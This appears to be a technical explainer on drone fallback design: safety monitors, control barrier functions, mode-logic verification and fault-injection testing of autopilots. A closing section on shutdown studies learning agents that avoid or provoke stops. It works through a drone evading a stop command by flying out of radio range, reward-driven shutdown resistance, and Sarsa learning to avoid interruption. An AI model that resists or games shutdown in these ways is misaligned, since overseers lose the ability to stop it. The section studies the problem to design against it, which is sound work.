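12 × 0.5 + 12² / (2 × 4) = 6 + 18 = 24 metres.

The switch must therefore come at least 24 metres from the wall. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so the limit changes quickly:

| Speed (m/s) | Reaction (m) | Braking (m) | Total (m) |
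|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| 12 | 6 | 18 | 24 |
| 18 | 9 | 40.5 | 49.5 |

The monitor must approve a command only if the drone's state will still be recoverable at the next check. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the drone travels 1.2 metres between checks, so a drone 24.5 metres from the wall is still inside the set but will be outside it by the next check.

For a drone flying straight at a wall, a formula describes the whole set. For more complicated motion there is usually no such formula, so the monitor can simulate the backup instead. Hobbs and colleagues set out the procedure:

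1. Take the command from the main controller and predict the next state.
2. From that state, simulate the backup for a fixed time.
3. Check that the simulated path breaks no limits and ends in a *backup set*, a region where the system can stay safely.
4. If it does, carry out the command. Otherwise, use the backup.

The backup set can be small and simple, such as a car at rest, an aircraft circling at a safe height or a spacecraft in an orbit that needs no fuel. The simulation adds all the states from which the backup controller can reach that set. A longer simulation covers more states but takes more computing power and becomes less accurate towards the end.

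The inspection drone can hover only temporarily, so the simulated path should continue to a landing place, or the monitor should also check that the drone will have enough energy to reach one.

### Control barrier functions

A Simplex monitor does nothing until the last safe moment and then lets the backup brake hard. A *control barrier function* can limit the main controller gradually instead. It is a function *h*(*x*) of the system's state *x* that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. Suppose the state changes according to

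d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*

where *u* is the command. Then *h* is a control barrier function if, at every state in the region,

sup over *u* in *U* of [*L_f h*(*x*) + *L_g h*(*x*)*u* + *α*(*h*(*x*))] ≥ 0.

*U* is the set of commands the motors can carry out, and "sup" means the best value that any of them can achieve. *L_f h* is the rate at which *h* would change without a command, and *L_g h* times *u* is what the command adds. The function *α* is zero at zero and increases with *h*. In plain terms, there must always be a possible command for which

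d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*α*(*h*).

The condition allows *h* to fall quickly far from the edge, only slowly close to it, and not at all at the edge, so the system never leaves the region. According to *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016), an earlier version of the condition did not allow *h* to fall anywhere. That would have prevented the drone from using any of its safety margin, even far from the wall.

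For the drone, let *m* be its distance from the wall and *v* its speed towards it. Ignoring the reaction time, a suitable function is *h* = *m* − *v*²/8, the distance that would be left after full braking. With *α*(*h*) = 0.5*h*, the inequality limits the drone's acceleration towards the wall to

4 × (0.5*h*/*v* − 1).

At 12 metres per second, this gives:

| Distance from the wall (m) | *h* (m) | Highest acceleration allowed (m/s²) |
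|---|---|---|
| 60 | 42 | 3 |
| 42 | 24 | 0 |
| 30 | 12 | −2 |
| 18 | 0 | −4 |

At 42 metres the drone may no longer speed up. At 30 metres it has to use half its braking power, and at 18 metres all of it. A filter applies the limit by choosing the permitted command closest to the main controller's command. If the main controller is already slowing the drone enough, the filter changes nothing.

The choice of *h* matters because the motors have limits. If *h* were just the distance from the wall, it would still be positive when the drone was too close to stop, and no available command would satisfy the inequality. Recent work deals with such limits. *ReLU Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Systems with Constrained Control* (2026) builds the safe region by combining smaller regions, each of which the system can stay inside. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025) gives a closed-form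 solution for barrier functions based on a backup controller. This is useful on small aircraft because the computer evaluates a formula instead of solving an optimisation problem at every step.

### Persistification: energy as a constraint on any task

*Persistification of Robotic Tasks* (Notomista and Egerstedt, 2019) uses the same method to keep robots from running out of energy, so that they can work for much longer than one battery charge lasts. At each moment, a filter takes the command for the robot's task, such as exploring a building, and picks the closest command that keeps the battery's energy between a minimum and a maximum. While the battery is well charged, the robot carries out its task freely. As the energy runs down, the constraint forces the robot towards a charger.

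For the inspection drone, *h* could be the battery's energy minus the reserve for flying home. In the headwind example used to calculate that reserve, each metre further from the dock adds 0.019 Wh to it, including the 20 per cent margin. Hovering uses 0.11 Wh per second and leaves the reserve unchanged, so *h* falls at that rate. If *α*(*h*) = 0.01*h* per second, the filter behaves as follows:

- Above about 11 Wh, the drone may hover, and with more energy it may fly further away.
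- Below 11 Wh, it has to move towards the dock.
- At zero, it has to fly home at a ground speed of at least 5.8 metres per second.

It can do this because it flies at 7 metres per second against the headwind. Without the 20 per cent margin in the reserve, it would need exactly that speed, and it could not satisfy the constraint in any stronger gust.

In Notomista and Egerstedt's model, the command moves the robot, and the robot's location determines whether it charges, but the command does not appear directly in the energy equation. They therefore turn the limit on energy into a second barrier function that does depend on the command. They deliberately leave the command out of the energy equation by assuming that the motors always draw maximum power, so a real battery should last longer than the model predicts. The model reproduced the battery's charging and discharging in a 24-hour record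 from a solar-powered robot.

The method was applied to exploration and surveillance, in simulation and on a team of wheeled robots. Its main advantage is that the designer does not have to build charging into each new task. The mission can keep the status "running" while the robot charges and resumes. But the constraint covers only energy, so the designer still has to make sure the charger works and isn't occupied by another robot.

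### Plans that always end in a safe stop

A controller can also plan ahead using *model predictive control*, in which it repeatedly works out a series of commands for the next few seconds, carries out the first one and plans again with new measurements. To make this safe, the designer requires every plan to end in a backup set.

Suppose the drone makes a new plan every half-second, and each plan is to fly on for half a second and then brake to a hover. At 12 metres per second, the drone covers 6 metres before braking and 18 while braking, so each plan needs 24 metres of clear space. If the planner finds a new plan in time, the drone follows it instead of braking. If the planner fails, for example because the computer is too slow or the path ahead is blocked, the drone brakes to a hover as its last plan specified.

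The planner therefore doesn't have to succeed every time. Hobbs and colleagues point out that even an unverified program can propose the backup plans, as long as a reliable monitor checks each one before the system depends on it. An automated car could use the same method to keep a minimal risk manoeuvre ready throughout a trip.

In another simulation, a 50-kilogram spacecraft has to stay at least 500 metres from a second spacecraft. Its thrusters produce at most 0.5 newtons in each direction, so it can brake at no more than 0.01 metres per second squared. Ignoring orbital effects, stopping from 1 metre per second would take 100 seconds and 50 metres. Its backup plans end on natural paths around the other spacecraft. If the main controller's command would leave it without such a plan, the monitor uses the backup plan's command instead.

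A stored plan relies on what was known at the last successful check, so it may lead the drone into a helicopter that has since entered the stopping area. The designer should therefore check each plan against where moving objects could go. This makes the drone fly more slowly near traffic.

### Learned controllers

A controller trained from data, such as a neural network, may respond unpredictably to a situation missing from its training. The methods above are useful for such a controller because their guarantees do not depend on how the main controller works, so the designer has to verify only the monitor, the switch and the backup. ASTM's 2021 edition is also meant to let developers update the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval.

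Nagarajan and colleagues describe an example from the standard's appendices, in which an autopilot keeps learning during flight. If it attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, a recovery function takes over. The pilot is a second backup and can disengage the autopilot or take the controls, so the cockpit has to show clearly which controller is flying.

A learned program can also propose the backup manoeuvre if the monitor checks it. In reinforcement learning, designers can put the filter, then called a *shield*, around the system during training. This prevents some dangerous experiments, but the system may come to rely on the shield, so removing it later could be unsafe.

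Learned controllers often work from camera images and other imprecise measurements, and a safety filter given the wrong position may allow a dangerous command. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) extends barrier functions to systems with only an approximate estimate of their own state. This kind of work improves the protection around a learned controller without making the controller more reliable. A monitor can stop a drone from hitting a transformer, but it won't detect that the drone is photographing the wrong one unless someone has built a check for that.

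### Where the guarantees fail

The proofs assume that the system model is correct. If a damaged propeller reduces the drone's braking from 4 to 3 metres per second squared, it needs 30 metres to stop. A monitor that still switches at 24 metres lets it hit the wall at 6 metres per second. In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn that Simplex may fail after a physical fault because the backup was designed for an undamaged system. They propose a version that handles both software and physical failures. A simpler precaution is to compare the predicted and actual response to each command in flight, and to slow the drone down if they differ.

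Late detection has a similar effect. If the drone takes 1 second to react instead of 0.5, it hits the wall at almost 7 metres per second. The sensor, monitor, switch and motors can each add delay, so the designer has to measure the total delay.

The backup may also share the fault that disabled the main controller. If both controllers use the same satellite receiver, a false position affects both, much as one software error disabled both inertial units on Ariane 501. Auto GCAS checks its own inputs because a navigation system failure could otherwise make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. An independent backup needs its own sensors, power and software, at least for the functions it can't do without.

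Designers can allow for these problems by adding safety margins, but large margins cause unnecessary interventions. To allow for both the weaker brakes and the slower reaction, the drone would have to switch 36 metres from the wall, which might rule out inspections in a crowded substation. It could instead keep the 24-metre limit by slowing to 9.4 metres per second. Limiting speed near obstacles is usually better than interrupting the flight repeatedly.

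False alarms are especially harmful when a person can switch the protection off. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots disable the system. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From this, the developers concluded that the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained before it was too late to avoid the ground. Pilots can also select a mode with smaller margins for low-level flying, which gives less protection.

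Sometimes the system cannot reach any safe state. Two hazards may require opposite responses, as when a drone has to climb to avoid a building but descend to avoid a helicopter. Hobbs and colleagues describe an experimental system that responds to the most critical danger first, even if this takes the aircraft across a geofence. A combined planner might avoid both dangers, but it is more expensive to develop and harder to verify. Nagarajan and colleagues list how to choose between several monitors and recovery functions as a problem for further research.

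Switching controllers cannot save a system that is already outside its recoverable set. If a drone doesn't have enough battery to reach any landing place, even the best controller can only choose where it comes down. The designer has to prevent this before take-off by restricting the flight to routes, speeds and weather in which at least one fallback works.

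## Testing fallback modes before relying on them

Daily flights soon expose errors in the substation drone's inspection route, but the drone may fly home on a lost link only once or twice a year. An error in that fallback can therefore stay hidden until an emergency. NEAR's script for an aborted burn lacked a command, and SOHO's operators first used a faulty gyro procedure on the day they lost contact with the spacecraft.

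Ordinary testing has the same bias. *Avis* (Taylor, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested drone autopilots in simulated flights of about 80 seconds, of which landing took less than four seconds. A tester who causes faults at random moments will rarely cause one during landing. A fallback also starts after something has gone wrong, so the tester has to create the fault as well as watch the response. Testers save effort by starting with checks on paper, then testing the software in simulation, and only then flying.

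### Four ways a shutdown command can be unsafe

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a method of hazard analysis developed by Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT. It starts from the observation that an accident can happen even though every part works, because a command was wrong for the situation. The analyst takes each command in turn and asks how it could cause harm in four ways. For the command that shuts down the drone's motors, the answers might be:

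| Unsafe control action | On the inspection drone | Resulting requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The drone has landed, but its rotors are still turning when a technician opens the dock | Motors stop within two seconds of a confirmed landing |
| Given when harmful | The last photograph triggers a shutdown at forty metres | The mission software can't stop the motors in the air |
| Given at the wrong time | The motors stop just before touchdown, and the drone drops onto the dock | Shutdown waits for fresh evidence of ground contact |
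| Ended too soon or applied too long | The stop signal ends while the rotors are still slowing, and they speed up again; or it stays on and blocks the next launch | The stop latches until a person or the launch procedure resets it |

These requirements can conflict. An operator may need to stop the motors in the air, for example to keep a runaway drone from reaching a motorway. The designer can provide a separate command for this, with its own confirmation step.

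The analyst then looks for ways each unsafe action could arise, including errors between the sender and the motors. In *Mission (Im)Possible*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) found an error of this kind in the PX4 autopilot. If a mission contains a command to disarm the motors, PX4 accepts it but drops the flag that forces the disarming. The operator believes the plan includes a forced shutdown, but the software that carries out the plan never receives one.

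### Checking every mode and trigger

Suppose the drone has six modes: standby in the dock, active, standby in the air, returning, landing and stopped. It has eight triggers: low energy, lost link, lost position, strong wind, a geofence breach, a motor fault, an operator's cancellation and an operator's stop. That makes 6 × 8 = 48 cases with a single trigger. The designer should write down a response for each, even if the response is to do nothing.

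Two triggers can also occur together. Eight triggers form 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs, which gives 6 × 28 = 168 further cases. If the order of the two triggers matters, there are 336.

Pairs of faults deserve this attention because software can handle each fault alone and still fail when both occur. Taylor and colleagues put an old PX4 error back into the code to see whether their method would find it. With the error in place, PX4 could handle a lost position or a low battery alone, but if the battery ran low after the drone had lost its position, the drone flew away. A likely reason is that the response to one fault depends on something the other has disabled. For instance, a drone returning because of a low battery needs to know its position.

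A person can review 216 cases, but not every longer sequence of events. A *model checker* is a program that explores these sequences in a simplified model of the system. It starts from the initial state and follows every possible transition until it finds no new states. It can then prove that a property holds in all of those states, or print a sequence of events that violates it.

Engineers write these properties in *temporal logic*. In the version used here, A means "on every possible path", E "on at least one path", G "at all times" and F "at some point".

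| Property | Formula | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| The drone can always get back to standby in the dock | AG EF standby | A stop that nobody can reset |
| The motors never stop in the air | AG ¬(airborne ∧ motors off) | A shutdown triggered by the last photograph |
| After a low-energy warning, the drone always lands | AG (low energy → AF landed) | An endless alternation between two modes |

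To prove that every mode can lead back to standby, the checker can work backwards:

1. It starts with standby in the dock.
2. It adds stopped, because a reset leads from there to standby.
3. It adds returning and landing, because both lead to stopped.
4. It adds active and standby in the air, because both lead to returning.

All six modes are now in the set, so the property holds. If the designer had forgotten the reset, the search would have ended at step 1 and exposed the mistake.

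A drone can satisfy the property "can always get back" and still fail to land. Liang and colleagues describe a drone in a narrow corridor between two no-fly zones. If wind pushes it into one zone, PX4 moves it back out, which can carry it into the other zone, and PX4 then moves it back again. The property holds because the operator can take over and land the drone. Without the operator, the drone may go back and forth until its battery runs out.

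A diagnostic program could get stuck in a similar loop. *On-Board Model-Based Fault Diagnosis for Autonomous Proximity Operations* (Schulte and Spencer, 2018) presents a general state machine for spacecraft and drones. After detecting a fault, the state machine normally tests for each known fault in turn, repeating the list until one of its responses solves the problem. A fault missing from the list could therefore keep it searching indefinitely. A model checker would find this loop if the model included an unknown fault, and the designer could then make the craft enter safe mode after a set number of rounds. In the most dangerous part of an operation, the design already avoids the delay by aborting before it diagnoses the fault.

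The proof applies to the model, and the real code may differ. In another case from Liang and colleagues, the operator tells PX4 to pause a mission and the mode changes to hold, but because of a timing error the navigation software can keep its old target, so the drone flies on towards the next waypoint. A designer using a model with a single variable for the mode would "prove" that the pause works. Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, consider formal verification impractical for a whole drone system like this and useful mainly for well-defined components. The mode logic is small enough to be such a component, but the designer still has to test the code that implements it.

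### Failing a motor in flight

In 2017, NASA's Langley Research Center combined a paper analysis with flight tests. Glaab and Logan's *Failure Mode Effects Analysis and Flight Testing for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* describes how specialists divided a small drone into 15 subsystems and rated each likely failure from 1 (no relevant effect) to 5 (catastrophic). In the flight tests, they prioritized failures whose effects could be serious but were hard to predict, such as the loss of one motor.

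Glaab and Logan modified two six-rotor drones so that a switch could fix one motor's throttle at a chosen value. They began with harmless settings and made the failures gradually worse. With one motor off, both drones could still hover but could barely navigate. One flew roughly straight until it reached a corner of its route, where it failed to turn. The researchers rated the effect on navigation as catastrophic, much worse than the specialists had expected.

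These flights suggest that a six-rotor drone should land where it is after a motor failure, although Glaab and Logan had yet to test the landing itself. A designer who knew only that the drone can hover on five motors might have it return home instead.

A motor stuck at high power was worse than one that had failed completely. Neither drone could recover a stable hover when the throttle was stuck at 50 per cent or more above its normal hovering value, and tests of complete failures alone would not have revealed this.

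The researchers also cut power to the satellite receiver of a fixed-wing drone. They expected its other sensors to keep it flying normally for a while, but it pitched down and began to descend almost immediately. The external compass turned out to share the receiver's power supply, so the test had disabled both. This makes it hard to tell how much of the reaction came from losing satellite positioning, but the test also revealed that a single power failure could disable both sensors, which the team had not planned to test.

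### Finding fallback errors in autopilot software

Simulation lets engineers cause thousands of failures without losing a drone. Taylor and colleagues simulated sensor failures around mode changes, when the software is most likely to rely on an assumption that has just become false. They found ten new errors, six in ArduPilot and four in PX4.

In one of these, the motion sensors failed when the drone was less than two metres above the ground. ArduPilot responded by starting a return using satellite altitude, which was too imprecise so close to the ground, and the drone crashed. Finishing the landing would have been safer. The method found this error within an hour, whereas Taylor and colleagues calculated that random fault injection would need nearly ten hours for a 98 per cent chance of finding it.

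*Fuzzing* tests software by running it on many varied inputs. *PGFUZZ* (Kim, Ozmen and colleagues, 2021) uses it to look for violations of written safety rules, such as the rule that a drone must enter a fallback mode if it receives signals from fewer than four satellites. The program estimates how close the drone is to breaking a rule and favours inputs that bring it closer. The tests showed that ArduPilot, contrary to its documentation, could open the parachute while the drone was still climbing, and the drone crashed.

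Most of the 156 errors in the three autopilots involved settings outside a workable range, and 90 made the autopilot software itself crash. Only seven broke a rule about responding to a lost satellite or radio signal. Another 41 broke the rule that a drone holding its position must stay there, which matters because holding is often the first stage of a fallback.

*RouthSearch* (2025) reports that badly chosen control parameters can make a drone in ArduPilot's Brake mode circle endlessly when it should stop, and can crash a drone in PX4's Hold mode. A test is therefore weak evidence of how a drone will behave with different settings. *PGPATCH* (2022), a follow-up to Kim and colleagues' work, reports that automatic repair produced correct patches for 258 of 297 logic errors, at an average of 12.5 minutes per patch.

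Chambers and colleagues focused on the transitions themselves. They ran 11,160 simulated tests on Drone Response, their own search-and-rescue software, which controls drones through PX4. The tests varied the mode, the command, the delay before the command, and conditions such as wind and satellite noise. They revealed seven distinct transition failures. The developers had found only one of them over 18 months, despite thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of real flights.

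Timing explains how such errors can survive. In one series, the pilot tried to take manual control during take-off:

| Delay before the pilot's command | Tests in which the software ignored it |
|---|---|
| 0.05 to 1 second | 100% |
| 1 to 5 seconds | 65% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 0% |

A tester who always waited six seconds would have concluded that the takeover worked. The real drone showed the same fault and took off without handing over control.

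The team tried six of the seven failures on a real drone, and four recurred. In one, the drone switched so violently between landing and following the software's commands that the pilot had to save it from crashing. The other two, both involving the geofence, did not recur because the real drone obeyed commands that the simulated one had ignored. In these cases the simulator showed failures that the real drone did not have, but an inaccurate simulator could just as easily miss a real failure.

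Liang and colleagues used language models for part of the search. One agent reads selected pieces of code and proposes a flaw, another writes a test and runs it in simulation, and a third compares the flight log with the prediction. The agents proposed 428 flaws, of which the researchers set aside 235 that needed hardware the simulator lacked. After further checks, 105 remained. In one of these, PX4 lets an operator move the home position into a no-fly zone during a flight, and a later return takes the drone there. In another, PX4 accepts a new no-fly zone but does not reliably recheck a mission already loaded.

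| Work | Errors found | Evidence that they are real |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues | 10 sensor-failure errors | Developers reproduced 2 |
| Kim and colleagues | 156 errors of all kinds | Developers acknowledged 106 |
| Chambers and colleagues | 7 transition failures | 4 of the 6 tested in flight recurred |
| Liang and colleagues | 105 logic flaws | Two experts checked the simulation results |

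The totals are not comparable, since a crash caused by an absurd setting counts the same as a return into a no-fly zone. They also don't show how likely a fallback is to fail. But new methods keep finding new errors in two widely used autopilots, so a designer should not assume that the fallbacks in popular software have already been tested.

### Repeating the test in service

A fallback that worked at delivery can stop working without anyone noticing. For example, the contacts in a parachute's release circuit may corrode, and normal flights will not reveal it. Engineers look for such faults with a *proof test*, a scheduled test of a function that is normally idle.

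Suppose hidden faults appear at a constant rate of *λ* per hour and a proof test every *T* hours finds and repairs them all. Just after a test, the probability that the circuit is faulty is zero. It then rises almost in a straight line to about *λT* just before the next test. The average probability that the circuit will fail when the drone needs it is therefore

*λT* / 2.

With *λ* = 0.000002 per hour and a test once a year (8,760 hours), the result is 0.0088. With a test every month (730 hours), it is 0.00073. In a fleet of 1,000 drones that each need the parachute once in ten years on average, almost one parachute a year would fail when needed if tests were yearly, compared with about one every 14 years if tests were monthly.

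The calculation assumes a complete test. Suppose the monthly test finds only 90 per cent of faults, because it checks the circuit but not the spring that ejects the parachute. Over a ten-year service life, the remaining 10 per cent contribute 0.1 × 0.000002 × 87,600 / 2, or another 0.0088. The total is 0.0094, which is slightly worse than a complete test once a year. Testing the whole chain from trigger to safe state is usually better than testing one part of it often. To test the response to a lost link, the operator can switch off the transmitter over clear ground and let the drone fly home, with a second pilot ready to take over.

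The test can also cause a fault, for instance if a technician disconnects the parachute and forgets to reconnect it, so the procedure should end with a check that the function is ready again.

The formula covers faults that develop over time. A software error is there from the start, and repeating the same test every month won't find it if the first test didn't. But an update can introduce new errors, so the software tests should run again after every update or change of settings.

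### Testing the operators

A fallback may also depend on a person knowing which mode the system is in. *Mode confusion* occurs when someone believes the system is in one mode while it is in another. Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied this problem in airline cockpits, where automation can change modes without a command from the pilots. Leveson and colleagues later listed design features that encourage mode confusion, including these indirect mode changes, inconsistent behaviour and poor feedback.

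A survey drone that drifted into a house in Wallsend had switched to a fallback mode designed to rely on the pilot for manual control. Chambers and colleagues note that the pilot did not realise at first that the mode had changed.

Training helps only if the operator can tell from the display what the drone is doing. With the PX4 pause error, the display shows hold mode while the drone is still flying towards an obstacle. A display should therefore show the drone's actual behaviour, such as its speed and current target, beside the mode name. It should also announce every automatic mode change and show what the operator has to do.

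An instructor can test operators by triggering a mode change in a simulator without warning and measuring how long they take to notice it and respond correctly. They have to do both within the time available. If a drone drifts at 5 metres per second and the nearest roof is 30 metres downwind, the operator has six seconds. If typical operators need ten, the designer has to change the fallback or keep the drone further from buildings.

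### Acceptance list

A designer might accept a fallback mode when:

1. Every single trigger and every pair has a written response that ends in a safe state.
2. The model checker finds no violation of the required properties.
3. The final software, with the settings that will fly, passes tests from every mode and with many different delays.
4. The real vehicle has completed the fallback with the fault present, all the way to the safe state.
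5. The proof-test interval meets the target, and a vehicle with an overdue test stays on the ground.
6. Operators notice an unannounced mode change in time to respond.

Run-time monitors can catch some remaining errors, but they need the same tests. AI agents also need tests in which a person sends a genuine stop request mid-task.

Successful flights alone can't establish a very low failure rate. A fallback that fails once in 100 uses still has a 5 per cent chance of working 300 times in a row. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability is below 0.00073, the drone would need to complete about 4,100 fallback flights under realistic conditions without a failure.

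Testing cannot show that the list of hazards is complete. If the railway at Lac-Mégantic had tested the parked train every night with its engine running, the brakes would have held every time, and the tests would not have revealed that the train could roll away once the engine was shut down.

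## Designing a learning agent's objective so that it accepts shutdown

A drone can learn to fly an inspection by reinforcement learning, in which it tries different actions and increasingly favours those that earn the most reward. The designer then has to check whether obeying a stop command earns the drone as much reward as evading it.

Suppose the drone earns a reward of 1 for a complete set of photographs and nothing otherwise. On one flight in five, the operator sends a stop command before the drone has finished. The drone must obey any command it receives, but it can avoid receiving one by flying behind a building that blocks the radio signal. The detour uses extra energy, which subtracts 0.05 from the reward.

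- *Complying* yields 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 on average.
- *Preventing the stop* yields 1 − 0.05 = 0.95.

A drone that maximises this reward will fly behind the building even if it has no wish to survive, because the reward depends only on mission status and a stopped drone takes no photographs. In general, preventing a stop increases expected reward whenever the probability of the stop, multiplied by the reward that would be lost if it happened, exceeds the reward lost by preventing it.

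Any penalty above 0.15 for evasion would be enough here, but the designer would have to recognise every form of evasion, and the drone might have had a good reason to fly behind the building. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) gives a harder case, in which the designer must distinguish an agent that resists shutdown by manipulating its user from one that merely avoids it by satisfying its user. That requires a judgement about what people want.

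### How general is the problem?

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents with very different goals would tend to protect themselves, because an agent can't pursue its goal once it is off. His argument assumes that the agent acts to achieve its goal and that shutdown would get in the way. But an agent may have several goals, including respect for human preferences, as Thorstad (2026) notes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. If the drone also lost 0.3 for defying its operator, evasion would yield 0.65 and the drone would comply.

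Nate Soares and colleagues (2015) introduced the term *corrigible* for an agent that lets its programmers correct it or turn it off. A corrigible agent also does not deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves the programmers' control as it changes. Soares and colleagues showed how hard it is to write a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes, that produces such an agent.

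Thornley describes the difficulty as a knife edge. Suppose an agent finds a short run exactly as good as a long one. If the long run then yields one more photograph, the agent prefers it and may resist shutdown, and if the long run gets slightly worse, the agent may seek shutdown. This assumes that the agent's preferences are *complete*, which roughly means that any tie between two options breaks as soon as either one improves.

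Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) asked what optimal agents would do under many different reward functions. In a much simplified version, an agent can end up in one of four states, one of which is "off". If each state is equally likely to carry the highest reward, "off" is the best choice in only one case out of four. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that counting reward functions in this way does little to predict how a particular agent will behave, because designers do not pick rewards at random.

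*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) applies a similar argument to a trained agent in a new situation. Suppose the agent's learned reward is 10 for shutting down and 1 for each visit to another state, and it can return often enough to make the visits worth 5 in total. The agent shuts down. Swapping the two rewards makes shutting down worth 1 and the visits worth 50, so the agent keeps running. Both reward functions would fit its training equally well if it had never encountered either state in training. When there are several states the agent can revisit, most ways of assigning the rewards favour staying on.

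This proof assumes that the agent cares enough about future reward. Using the proof to make a prediction also requires assuming that training is equally likely to produce any reward function consistent with it. Thorstad finds the second assumption implausible, because current systems learn general features and apply them to new cases. For example, a drone that has learned to avoid ten types of crane will probably avoid an eleventh.

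Thornley also published a theorem in 2024 about an agent that can press a shutdown button, prevent others from pressing it, or leave it alone. Five of its six assumptions are standard conditions on preferences and planning, such as transitivity. The sixth is that the agent has no preference about tampering with the button as such, only about what happens afterwards. Under these assumptions, the agent prevents others from pressing the button when it prefers what would happen if the button stayed unpressed, and presses the button itself when it prefers what would happen after shutdown.

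Thorstad replies that a request to shut down can change what the agent prefers. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. An agent that cares about human wishes may likewise prefer to shut down once someone has asked it to, and may take the request as a warning of harm it had not foreseen.

Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that agents would resist shutdown even when their actions were leading to a catastrophe for humanity, and he makes a good case that the arguments for it need further assumptions. A drone designer faces a smaller problem that arises under fewer assumptions. If the reward counts only finished missions, a drone can get more reward by evading shutdown.

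### Utility indifference: paying for the stop

Stuart Armstrong proposed giving the agent a compensatory reward equal to the reward it would lose by being stopped. If the drone receives 1 whenever the operator stops it, complying yields 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.0, while preventing the stop still yields 0.95, so the drone complies.

If the shutdown reward is 1.2, complying yields 0.8 + 0.24 = 1.04, but a drone that makes sure it is stopped gets the full 1.2. The drone will therefore provoke a stop whenever doing so takes less than 0.16 off that reward, perhaps by flying towards a fence until the operator reacts. If the shutdown reward is below 0.75, the drone goes back to evading the command. If evasion took only 0.01 off the drone's reward, the shutdown reward would have to be at least 0.95, so a smaller deduction for evasion leaves less margin for error.

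The right compensating reward also changes during the flight. If rising wind cuts the chance of finishing to 60 per cent, the drone loses only 0.6 in expected reward by stopping, and a compensating reward of 1 would make it prefer to be stopped. The designer therefore needs a running estimate of the reward the agent could still have earned, and the agent may exploit any error in that estimate.

Even a perfect compensating reward gives the drone no reason to maintain the stop mechanism. If its command receiver fails, the drone expects a reward of 1 whether or not the receiver is repaired, so it won't give up even 0.01 of reward to fix it. This falls short of what Soares and colleagues wanted from a corrigible agent. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still describes building a stably indifferent agent as an unsolved design problem.

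### Safe interruptibility: keeping stops out of the lesson

Being stopped can also bias an agent that keeps learning in service. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and someone has to shut the robot down and bring it in. This lowers the average reward for a trip outside to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner values the outdoor work more.

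"Safely Interruptible Agents" proposes treating an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour, not as part of its environment. While interrupted, the agent follows a separate policy, such as "stop moving". An agent is *safely interruptible* if its learned behaviour still approaches what would be best if there were no further interruptions. Such an agent has no reason to prevent interruptions or to seek them.

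Whether an agent has this property depends on its learning rule. Two common rules both keep a table *Q*(*s*, *a*), which estimates the total future reward from taking action *a* in state *s*. After each step, the agent moves its estimate towards a target, where *r* is the reward it just received, *s*′ the new state and *γ* the weight on future reward:

- Q-learning uses *r* + *γ* × the highest *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) over all actions *a*′.
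- Sarsa uses *r* + *γ* × *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) for the action *a*′ that the agent actually takes next.

An example adapted from their proof shows the difference. The drone can earn 0.9 per step near the dock or 1 per step in the far yard, with *γ* = 0.5. Staying near the dock is worth 0.9 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.8, and working in the far yard is worth 2. But in the far yard, the operator interrupts half the time and forces a step that earns nothing. That step is worth 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1, while the best action there is worth 2.

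| Target for flying to the far yard | No interruption | Interruption | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 | 2 |
| Sarsa | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 | 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 | 1.75 |

Q-learning updates its estimate using the best action, even when the operator forces the drone to take a different one, so the interruption does not affect the estimate. Sarsa learns from the forced action, so its estimate is at most 1.75, and later interruptions lower it further. Because this is less than 1.8, the drone learns to avoid the place where people interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong's Safe Sarsa corrects this by updating its table with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one.

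The proof of this guarantee allows the agent to ignore the button sometimes, more often early in training, because an agent that people always interrupt in the same situation may never find out what would have happened next. On one schedule that satisfies the proof, the agent obeys with probability 1 − 1/√*n* on its *n*th visit to a situation, which is 90 per cent on the 100th visit and 99 per cent on the 10,000th. That is too unreliable for a stop button on a real drone, so this stage of training belongs in a simulator.

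The property also holds only in the limit of infinite learning, and only for some algorithms. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether every algorithm can easily be given it, including policy search, which adjusts behaviour directly. This is a serious gap because developers commonly train language-model agents with such methods.

An agent that behaves as if nobody will ever interrupt it again also does not prepare for interruptions. If the warehouse robot shuts down every night at two o'clock, it should put its box down first. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

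### A time limit is not a failure

A similar bias can come from the training software. Developers usually cut off each practice run after a fixed number of steps, often 1,000. If the software records this cut-off as the end of the task, the agent learns that no reward could have followed.

Suppose the drone earns a reward of 1 for every second of steady hovering, and *γ* is 0.99. The true value of hovering is 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. If the software treats the cut-off like a crash, the target for the last second is 1 instead of 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. The drone's observations don't include the time, so this low target reduces its estimate for hovering in general. With runs of 1,000 seconds, the estimate settles at about 91. With runs of 100 seconds, it settles at about 50, although the true value is still 100.

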